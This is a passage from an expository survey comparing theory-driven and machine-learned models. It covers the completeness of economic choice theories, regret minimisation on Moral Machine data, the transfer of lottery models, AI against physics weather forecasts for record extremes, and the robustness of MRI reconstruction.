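Without its curved value function for money, the theory loses four points of completeness and becomes much more restrictive, so most of its success comes from how it weights probabilities. Its success on two-outcome lotteries is only moderate evidence for the full theory. The full theory's restrictiveness rises to 0.50 on three-outcome lotteries, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence.

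The cognitive hierarchy model, by contrast, fitted most invented play badly but real play much better, which suggests that it captures a real regularity. These results are another reason not to judge how much a model assumes by its number of parameters. On two-outcome lotteries, prospect theory assumes less than its three parameters suggest.

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, objects that the two measures often leave a comparison undecided, because the more complete theory is usually also the less restrictive one. Cueva combines fit and flexibility in a single number:

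−log(probability of the data under the best fit) + complexity

The complexity term is the logarithm of a sum, over all possible data sets, of each data set's probability under the theory's best fit to it. The term is large for a theory that can fit many data sets, and the method selects the theory with the lowest total. In Cueva's simulations, a version of expected utility and a theory that only weights probabilities each had two parameters, but their complexities were 1.88 and 5.12. To be selected, the weighting theory must therefore make the data about 26 times as probable as expected utility does. When expected utility had generated the data, two standard criteria that count parameters identified it 48 per cent of the time, while Cueva's identified it 99 per cent of the time. On the Zurich lotteries, the method favours simple probability-weighting models over fuller versions of prospect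 theory, in line with the table.

The measures so far let the researcher choose a theory's parameters after seeing the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead draws the parameters from the range that earlier studies found plausible, without fitting them to the data. Prospect theory then keeps 66 per cent of the completeness it has when fitted. Expected utility keeps 85 per cent, though its fitted completeness is much smaller. Disappointment aversion, in which outcomes that fall short of expectations count extra, keeps only 3 per cent. Einsiedler also finds that the theories' formulas rule out little conceivable behaviour, while the published parameter values rule out most of what the formulas allow. Much of what prospect theory assumes therefore lies in the parameter values economists expect to find, which act as a soft preference that data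 can overrule.

### Scientific regret minimisation

Completeness measures the size of a gap but does not locate its source. The usual way to locate it is to look at the cases where a theory's predictions are furthest from the data. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, argue that this misleads researchers when a data set contains very many different cases. Let f(x) be the true answer in case x, g(x) the theory's prediction, and y the recorded answer, which includes random noise with variance σ². Then

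average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

With enough different cases, the largest differences between y and g are mostly noise. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compare the theory with a neural network trained on the same data. The network's errors shrink as the data grow, and eventually its predictions are closer to f than the data are. In practice, they treated the data set as large enough once the network predicted better than the theory. They use the word "regret" because the theory could have avoided any error that the network avoids.

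They applied this to 15 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks which of two groups a self-driving car should hit. In their starting theory, each type of character had a utility, and a side's value was the sum of its characters' utilities, minus a penalty if saving that side required the car to swerve and another if its members were crossing illegally. A logistic function converted the difference in value between the two sides into the probability of saving each one.

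This theory differed most from the data on a dilemma in which a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. In the data, 99.4 per cent of 649 participants let the people die, whereas the theory predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. Between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of participants made that choice in 44 similar dilemmas, so the record for this one was probably faulty. Changing the theory to fit that record would have made the theory worse.

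The largest gaps between the theory and the network were more informative. They occurred in dilemmas where the car had to swerve and hit an animal crossing legally, or stay on course and hit a person crossing illegally. In one of these, the theory predicted that 70 per cent of participants would let the person die. The network predicted 27 per cent, and the actual figure was 30. The theory's two penalties added up to more than the difference in utility between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that favours people over animals whatever the signal and the car's path. They then repeated the comparison, adding other contrasts, such as old against young, and then combinations of these features.

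| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting theory | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| With six contrasts between groups | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

Leaving out some rules had reduced the theory's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The final theory matches the network but may still be incomplete, because the network's accuracy is only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy. A lookup table scored 80.4 per cent, but it was tested on the same answers used to fill it, so its score is too optimistic. The best achievable accuracy therefore lies between the network's score and the table's, and if guessing is the naive rule, the final theory is between 88 and 100 per cent complete.

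Searching through errors for patterns can also turn up chance results, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings in new experiments with new participants. When the alternative was to save a dog, participants saved criminals at rates 11 to 28 per cent lower than those for other people. They blamed children less for crossing illegally when no adult was with them, although one of the four predicted differences was not significant. When there was no crossing signal, participants treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but gave a woman or an athlete more benefit of the doubt. These results are stronger evidence than the rise in accuracy, since a theory can match a network's scores in a different way, as the extended models of students' learning probably did.

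The same approach has worked for games. Liang describes a study that looked at the games where a machine-learning algorithm predicted people's first moves correctly and a leading theory did not. In these games people acted as if they were averse to risk, which the theory did not allow for. With risk aversion added, the theory matched the algorithm and continued to predict well in new games.

Agrawal and colleagues needed millions of answers to train their network, and people to spot the patterns in what it predicted well. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) instead used Centaur, a model already trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, and replaced the people with a language model, Qwen3-32B. They gave Qwen3-32B the theory as a short computer program, together with the answers that Centaur had predicted better than the theory did,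 and it rewrote the program. They repeated this five times.

Participants in the test chose between two products after seeing which of them four experts approved. The experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time when their ratings of the two products differed. The researchers started from three simple rules, such as counting the approvals, and ran the procedure ten times from each. They scored the resulting theories on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The thirty final theories averaged 80.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The best scored 71.7, but this may be partly due to chance, because it was the lowest of thirty scores and was measured on the same participants whose answers had guided the revisions. Several of the theories gave extra weight to the most reliable expert. The test covered only one simple task, and the researchers expect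 that harder ones may need more feedback than a list of failures.

### From one group of people to another

All these comparisons test a theory and a black box on the kind of data they were fitted to. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) also measured how well models transfer to other kinds of data. They collected certainty equivalents for two-outcome lotteries from 44 groups of participants (subject pools) in 14 published papers. They then compared expected utility and prospect theory with two black boxes: a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from the answers to similar lotteries.

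Within a pool, the black boxes predicted slightly better than the theories. Each had a lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools, and on average prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's. The researchers then fitted every method to one pool and tested it on another, for all pairs of pools. Some pools are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods reached when fitted to the target pool. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this normalised error were 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest, so the forest often transferred as well as the theory, but its failures were much worse.

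Andrews and colleagues tested whether the forest transferred badly because it had learned the quirks of one group of people. If so, it should also transfer badly between groups that answered the same questions. They used 30 pools of people from a single international study, of which 29 had valued the same 27 lotteries and the other had valued 23 of them. The ranges of transfer error for the theories and the black boxes were indistinguishable. When only the people change, all the methods make similar errors, because each has learned how the first group answered those questions.

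When the lotteries change, a method has to extrapolate to inputs it has not seen. In an example adapted from Andrews and colleagues, people value a lottery with an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. Expected utility fits this exactly with an α of about 0.58, and so does a decision tree that always predicts 3. If another group values the same lottery at 4 dollars, both methods are off by a dollar. But suppose a new lottery pays 20 dollars with probability 0.1 and 10 dollars otherwise, and people value it at 11. Expected utility predicts 10.87, while the tree still predicts 3, less than the smallest possible prize. Expected utility does better here because its formula relates the values of all lotteries to one another, so fitting α to one lottery also gives predictions for the others.

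Prospect theory can fit most patterns of answers to a given set of lotteries, yet it still transfers well because its few parameters, once fitted, determine its predictions for every other lottery. A random forest, however, predicts by averaging answers from its training data, so it can never predict more than the highest of them.

Andrews and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of the forest's transfer error to prospect theory's from features of the lotteries, such as the average prize, without using people's answers. Their predictions had about 70 per cent less squared error than always predicting the same ratio. The most useful predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training lotteries. In three pools, only the probabilities varied. The forest's error was predicted to be 5.47 times the theory's after training on one of these pools, and 1.43 times after training on any other.

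Those three pools account for 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or about 7 per cent, enough to raise a 95th percentile considerably. The figure of 6.42 therefore partly reflects how a flexible learner performs after training on very uniform questions. Andrews and colleagues also used standard settings for the black boxes, after finding that tuning them within a pool made transfer worse. When they trained on three pools at a time instead of one, the theories still transferred better, but by a smaller margin.

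## Which holds up better when conditions change?

When applied to new lotteries, economic theories had fewer bad failures than a random forest, which is evidence against the idea that classical models are more brittle. The stakes are higher in weather forecasting and medical imaging. In both fields, researchers reported that deep networks failed under unusual conditions in which the classical method still worked. When others repeated the comparisons on more equal terms, much of the difference shrank or reversed.

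### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the atmosphere's present state that combines recent observations with an earlier forecast. A computer divides the atmosphere into cells, uses the equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate the state a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the day in question. The leading system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), includes a high-resolution run called HRES with cells about 9 kilometres wide. The central assumptions of this classical model are true, since its equations are among the best-tested in science, but some of its details are inaccurate because it has to approximate processes smaller than a cell, such as turbulence near the ground.

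A learned forecast uses a neural network instead of the equations. The network usually trains on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and the main learned models use the data from 1979 onwards. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, and FuXi, from a team in Shanghai, also build long forecasts out of short steps. These networks aren't given the laws of motion, but they still depend on physics, because ECMWF uses a physics model to produce ERA5 and the analyses from which the networks start.

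Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so forecasters run the same model many times from slightly different states and call the collection of runs an ensemble. If the temperature exceeds 35 degrees in 10 of 50 runs, they can put the chance of that happening at about 20 per cent.

### Records from 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested both kinds of model on weather outside the range of the training data. For each land cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that went beyond these values. In 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although many of these came from the same event in neighbouring cells.

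Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three networks predicted wind better. But HRES beat all three on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The networks forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, while those of HRES grew much less.

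Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. That would make them similar to the random forest that could never predict a higher price for a lottery than it had seen. They argued that HRES has no such cap because the laws of physics hold beyond the range of past weather. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved, pointed out in the same article that the three networks belonged to an older generation.

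### Why a good average looks bad on record days

GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, so it tends to predict the mean of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error, which leads to the median. Both the mean and the median are milder than the most extreme possible outcomes, so the training loss alone can produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found.

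Suppose the temperature on some date varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and a physics model forecasts the true temperature plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The forecast varies more than the weather, so a forecast far above normal is usually a little too high. Multiplying the forecast's departure from normal by 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 minimises squared error. If the temperature and the error are both Gaussian, the same factor also minimises absolute error. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of the original and scaled forecasts in degrees.

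| True departure from normal | Original forecast | Shrunken forecast | Average error of the shrunken forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 2.00 | 1.79 | 0 |
| 8 degrees above | 2.00 | 2.26 | −1.6 |
| 12 degrees above | 2.00 | 2.88 | −2.4 |
| 16 degrees above | 2.00 | 3.58 | −3.2 |

The shrunken forecast is better overall but worse on the hottest days, and its bias grows linearly with temperature. However, it has no upper limit, and it contains the same information as the original, since multiplying it by 1.25 recovers the original. This is another criterion mismatch, because the forecaster minimises squared error over all days but someone else judges the forecast on record days.

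Choosing the test days by their outcome also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who predicted record heat every day would look accurate on the days that broke records. To address this problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record. They also varied the threshold at which a forecast counts as predicting a record, and compared the share of records each model caught with the share of its warnings that came true. HRES did better in both checks. The second result is harder to attribute to averaging, because lowering the threshold makes up for uniform shrinkage. However, in the main tests they scored HRES against ECMWF's own analysis and the networks against ERA5, so the targets differed slightly. When they also scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against ECMWF's analysis,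 HRES again had smaller errors on records.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the effect of shrinkage. For each place and lead time, they converted every model's forecasts into the probabilities that best fitted the outcomes, requiring only that a higher forecast never imply lower temperatures. In the example above, this would give the original and the shrunken forecast identical probabilities. They based their method on a measure from *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025), which had already ranked GraphCast above HRES for ordinary weather.

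After Biegert and colleagues converted the forecasts to probabilities, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records from 2020 for every variable, type of record and lead time. They used ERA5 as the reference for all the models. Because they fitted the conversion to the same year they tested, the result reflects the information in the forecasts, not the quality of the forecasts a forecaster could have issued at the time. Their method could not be used to predict future records, because it builds its probabilities from past outcomes. If those outcomes belong to the archive that defines the record, the method gives a new record zero probability.

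### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

Forecasters can avoid the problem of averages by comparing ensembles with ensembles. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, y is the temperature that occurred, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the squared difference between F(z) and 1{y ≤ z} over all temperatures z.

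Suppose an ensemble forecasts 36, 38 and 40 degrees, and the temperature turns out to be 40. Between 36 and 38, the cumulative forecast probability is 1/3 when it should be 0, which adds 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22 to the CRPS. Between 38 and 40 it is 2/3, which adds 2 × (2/3)² = 0.89, so the score is 1.11. A single forecast of 38 would score 2, because the CRPS of a single value is its absolute error. Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting probabilities they do not believe.

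One can focus the score on records by adding up the gap only above the old record. If the old record is 39 degrees, the ensemble scores 0.44 and the single forecast of 38 scores 1. On a day that reached only 37 degrees, the ensemble would score 0.11 because it gave some probability to a record, and the single forecast would score 0. The measure covers every day and penalises both missed records and false alarms, so a forecaster cannot gain by always predicting a record. A simpler measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, counted as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

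### Learned ensembles on record heat

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argued that Zhang and colleagues had compared different kinds of forecast. The networks were designed to forecast the middle of the possible outcomes, while HRES forecasts one physically possible course of the weather and does not shrink towards the average. To show the effect, Wessel and colleagues compared HRES with ECMWF's ensemble average. HRES gave the higher forecast in more than 80 per cent of record cases and had a much smaller error.

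This only partly supports their point. If HRES were just a random member of a reliable ensemble, it would lie above the ensemble average on about half of the records. It does so on 80 per cent, which suggests that HRES also has some information the ensemble average lacks, or that the ensemble is too cool.

In their main test, Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble. WeatherGen is the operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, and WeatherNext 2, also from Google, was trained by minimising the CRPS. Both start from ECMWF analyses. The test covered forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, with ECMWF's analysis as the reference. The table gives results for three days ahead, except for the share of missed records, which covers all lead times. The corrected ensemble in the second row is the physics ensemble after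 a statistical adjustment.

| Forecast | Improvement in CRPS, all days | Improvement in Brier score, heat records | Records above every member | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | – | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Corrected physics ensemble | 14% | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

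Both learned ensembles beat the physics ensemble on record heat in every region and at every lead time. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any of the 50 physics ensemble members predicted, even twelve hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

With a reliable ensemble of 50, the outcome should be above every member in about 2 per cent of cases. On record days the share would be higher even for a perfect ensemble, because selecting the hottest outcomes also selects cases in which the forecast was too low. The 9 to 17 per cent of records that were above every WeatherNext 2 member therefore do not in themselves indicate a fault. The gap between that share and the physics ensemble's 39 to 45 per cent does reflect a fault in the physics ensemble, since it also forecast records too seldom.

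### What a statistical correction achieves

Weather services rarely publish the raw output of a physics ensemble. They first adjust it using its past errors. Wessel and colleagues used a standard method that replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution:

mean = a + b × (ensemble average) + a seasonal term

variance = γ + δ × (ensemble variance)

They estimated the constants separately for each cell and lead time from the forecasts of 2018 and 2019. If the ensemble is always two degrees too cool in a valley, for example, the constant a can add two degrees. A large γ can widen an ensemble whose members agree too closely.

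This correction removed 14 percentage points of WeatherNext 2's 25-point lead on all days, and 14 of its 24-point lead on records. It also cut the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member to the level of the learned ensembles. More than half of the best learned ensemble's lead therefore came from errors that forecasters could remove without changing the physics model, just as engineers had improved the Kalman filter by resetting its noise levels.

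The correction also makes a false assumption, that of a normal distribution. Wessel and colleagues think this distribution gives too much probability to extreme heat, since the corrected ensemble predicted about 1.4 records for each one that occurred. That is partly why it missed few records. Weather services use more elaborate corrections, which might narrow the gap further, but they could correct the learned ensembles too.

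### Whose version of the weather?

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell of the globe, so researchers have to choose a reconstruction to treat as the truth. This choice matters far more for records than for ordinary days. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the learned ensembles lost most of their lead on records, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. By contrast, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, clearly beat the physics ensemble against ERA5 in 2020 but did worst of all against the operational analysis. The networks had learned the biases of whichever reconstruction they trained on. For example, the operational analysis contains local detail over mountains that ERA5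 smooths out, so a network that reproduces this detail scores better against the operational analysis and worse against ERA5.

Readings from 5,778 weather stations gave a more neutral test, although both reconstructions also use station data. The learned ensembles still led in this test, but by less than in the headline figures. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10 per cent three days ahead and by 19 per cent three and a half days ahead, when it was daytime over most land. WeatherGen improved it by 7 and 16 per cent. Both learned ensembles missed about half of the records entirely, and the physics ensemble missed 62 to 63 per cent.

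### Cold, wind and records broken by a wide margin

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, extended the comparison to cold and wind and to forecasts ten days ahead. They compared four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with the physics ensemble on a common 1.5-degree grid, using ERA5 as the main reference. They scored the forecasts with the CRPS restricted to values beyond the old record. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles improved on the physics ensemble's score by 18 to 34 per cent for heat and 34 to 41 per cent for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains were 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold.

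For wind, three of the learned ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better two days ahead, but a small version of GenCast was 29 per cent worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen remained better at every lead time for winds far beyond the old record.

For heat, the learned ensembles' relative lead grew as the threshold moved further beyond the record, the opposite of what a soft cap would suggest. But much of that growth came from ordinary days. Measured against ERA5, the physics ensemble forecast the most extreme heat about eight times too often, so a rival could gain by raising fewer false alarms. Even with the threshold at the old record, about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's gain two days ahead came from cases in which no record was set. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but it is poor evidence that a network can predict heat beyond its training data. On the 28 cases furthest beyond the record, WeatherNext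 2's full range of forecasts was 18 per cent worse than the physics ensemble's.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the single forecasts that Zhang and colleagues had tested. For the heat and cold records of 2020, two days ahead, the three networks had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference for all of them, but HRES had the smallest errors when its own analysis was the reference. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the networks with either reference. Averaging may explain this too, since it flattens sharp wind peaks, but they did not isolate the cause.

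Zhang and colleagues predicted that learned ensembles would probably have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same past weather, but later results for heat and cold count against this. In slides dated 7 May 2026, they limited their conclusion to models that issue a single forecast and described the evaluation of learned ensembles as ongoing. Zhang also worked with Biegert and colleagues to compare forecasts of records in 2022, giving every model the same starting data and the same reference. HRES performed best when the models were judged only on days with a record. After all the models were recalibrated in the same way, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. Biegert and colleagues report that the networks separated likely from unlikely records about as well as HRES did, and that most of the difference came from poor calibration, such as forecasting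 records too rarely.

### Training on an older climate

A network can forecast a local record without extrapolating far because it also learns from places where similar conditions are common. A temperature of 40 degrees, for example, is exceptional in London but common in southern Spain. A warmer climate is a harder test because it changes the whole planet at once.

In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg (2025) found that the networks Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet underestimated winter land temperatures in the northern hemisphere from 2020 to 2025. Their forecasts resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier, and the cold bias was strongest for the hottest temperatures. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) describes tests in simulated climates, from pre-industrial conditions to a world 2.9 degrees warmer. The networks forecast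 skilfully in all of them, but two drifted towards the cooler present climate when they started from the warmer one.

This bias does come from an assumption. Training a network only on past weather builds in the assumption that the climate will not change, much as the two-state model of the wristband assumes that every hour of the night is alike. Averaging alone does not explain a bias towards a particular decade. The laws of physics do not depend on the decade, so the advantage that Zhang and colleagues claimed for them is real here, though learned ensembles have still led on recent heat despite the errors this bias causes.

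Most of the networks' remaining apparent disadvantage came from how the comparison was set up. Training for the smallest average error made their forecasts too mild, and a different reference could reverse the ranking on temperature. The two later studies of learned ensembles are also limited, since they cover only 2022 and exclude rainfall and tropical cyclones. Wessel and colleagues say they have not ruled out limits to extrapolation. The systems differ in training data, grid, starting states and ensemble design, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of building in the laws of physics.

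### Building an image from an incomplete scan

Each measurement from a magnetic resonance scanner gives the strength of one wave pattern in the image, and a computer reconstructs the image from all of them. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan, which helps patients who cannot lie still. But it leaves fewer measurements than pixels, so many different images fit the data, and which of them a reconstruction method produces depends on its assumptions.

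Suppose an image has three pixels, a, b and c, and the scanner measures a + b = 4 and b + c = 4. The images (0, 4, 0), (2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 4) all fit, as do infinitely many others. The classical approach, compressed sensing, assumes that the image is sparse, meaning that most of its values are zero in some suitable description. It looks for the image x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of Wx)

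where y contains the measurements, A describes the scanner, and W translates the image into the description in which it should be sparse. The number λ sets how strongly the method prefers sparse images to a close fit. If W leaves the three pixels as they are and λ is small, the method returns almost exactly (0, 4, 0), because the absolute values then add up to 4, against 6 for (2, 2, 2) and 8 for (4, 0, 4). A common alternative, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels instead. It would choose the even image (2, 2, 2).

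A network learns its preference from examples. Engineers take complete scans, delete some of the measurements and train the network to recover the original image. If all the training images were evenly grey, the network would probably also return (2, 2, 2). That would be wrong for a patient with a single bright spot, just as compressed sensing would be wrong for a patient whose tissue was evenly grey. Some networks also contain the scanner's equations, and alternate between a learned correction and a step that makes the image fit the measurements again.

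### Disturbances designed for one side

Vegard Antun and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, tested six networks for magnetic resonance imaging and X-ray tomography. They searched for tiny changes to the input that would most damage the output, and found some too small to notice that produced severe false patterns. When they added small details to the images, such as a tumour might cause, some networks blurred or lost them. When they gave the networks more measurements than in training, some of the images got worse. Sparsity-based methods worked well on the same data.

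The first test did not treat the two methods equally. Antun and colleagues computed each tiny change to do the most harm to a particular network, then gave the same altered data to the sparsity-based method. Their results show that a disturbance designed for one method need not harm another. A fair comparison requires searching for the worst disturbance for each method.

In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) compared trained networks, a sparsity-based method and networks that reconstruct a single scan without any training data. All of them were vulnerable to small changes designed to disrupt them. The methods also lost similar amounts of quality under changes that hospitals encounter, where new scans come from a different source or show a different part of the body, such as brains instead of knees. The trained networks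 therefore kept their lead. They also recovered fine details better, as methods with better overall image quality tended to do.

A method without training data can still do worse when the data change, because somebody has to set λ, usually using one collection of scans. A value that removes noise from knee scans may remove fine structure from brain scans. The speech recogniser trained on a close microphone and then used with a distant one had the same problem on a larger scale.

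Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion with total variation as the classical method. Total variation is a demanding comparison because it has been proved robust under suitable conditions. They computed the worst disturbance for each method, on artificial problems and on real knee scans, and found that ordinary networks withstood both these disturbances and random noise. They also found that training on measurements without noise makes networks fragile. A network trained only on perfect data can learn to rely on differences far smaller than a real scanner's errors. Adding random noise during training removes much of the problem, just as varying the simulated thrust and drag can make a drone's controller more tolerant.

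### Accuracy against stability

Later research has shifted from comparing the stability of different methods to identifying when any method must be unstable. *The Troublesome Kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2025) proves results that apply to every reconstruction method, learned or classical. The kernel is the set of changes to an image that leave its measurements unchanged. Changes that alter the measurements only slightly cause nearly the same trouble.

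For example, suppose a scanner measures two pixels, a and b, through their sum, a + b, and a very weak signal, 0.01 × (a − b). Healthy tissue with the values (5, 5) gives readings of 10 and 0, while tissue with a lesion, (6, 4), gives 10 and 0.02. A method that gets both images right has to change each pixel by a full unit when the second reading changes by 0.02, so a measurement error of that size can create a false lesion or hide a real one. A method that ignores the weak signal and always returns (5, 5) is stable but never finds a lesion. Neural networks and sparsity-based methods both face this conflict. A stronger signal would remove it, as would reliable knowledge that one of the two images cannot occur.

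Gottschling and colleagues showed that a method that does unusually well on a few images can transfer their details to others, where they look realistic but are false. They also showed that these failures are not rare in the methods that produce them, and that standard training can encourage them. Networks are more prone to such failures in practice because training makes them so accurate on the training images. A sparsity-based method that was equally accurate on the same images would face the same risk.

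More varied training data can help with the more ordinary changes in conditions. Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, trained networks on a mixture of scanners and body parts. These networks performed as well as or better than networks trained on the best single source when tested on new kinds of scan, and lost no accuracy on familiar ones. Training on knees alone builds in the assumption that every image will look like a knee, and the more varied data corrected this without a change in the network's design.

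Antun and colleagues were therefore right that networks can fail badly, but their comparison exaggerated the difference between networks and classical methods. Networks trained without noise fail because of a false assumption, and so do methods of either kind when applied to scans unlike the ones their designers tuned them on. The main remaining advantage of sparsity-based methods is that their assumption is explicit. Mathematicians can prove a limit on the reconstruction error if the image really is sparse, and a hospital that has no complete scans for training can still use these methods.
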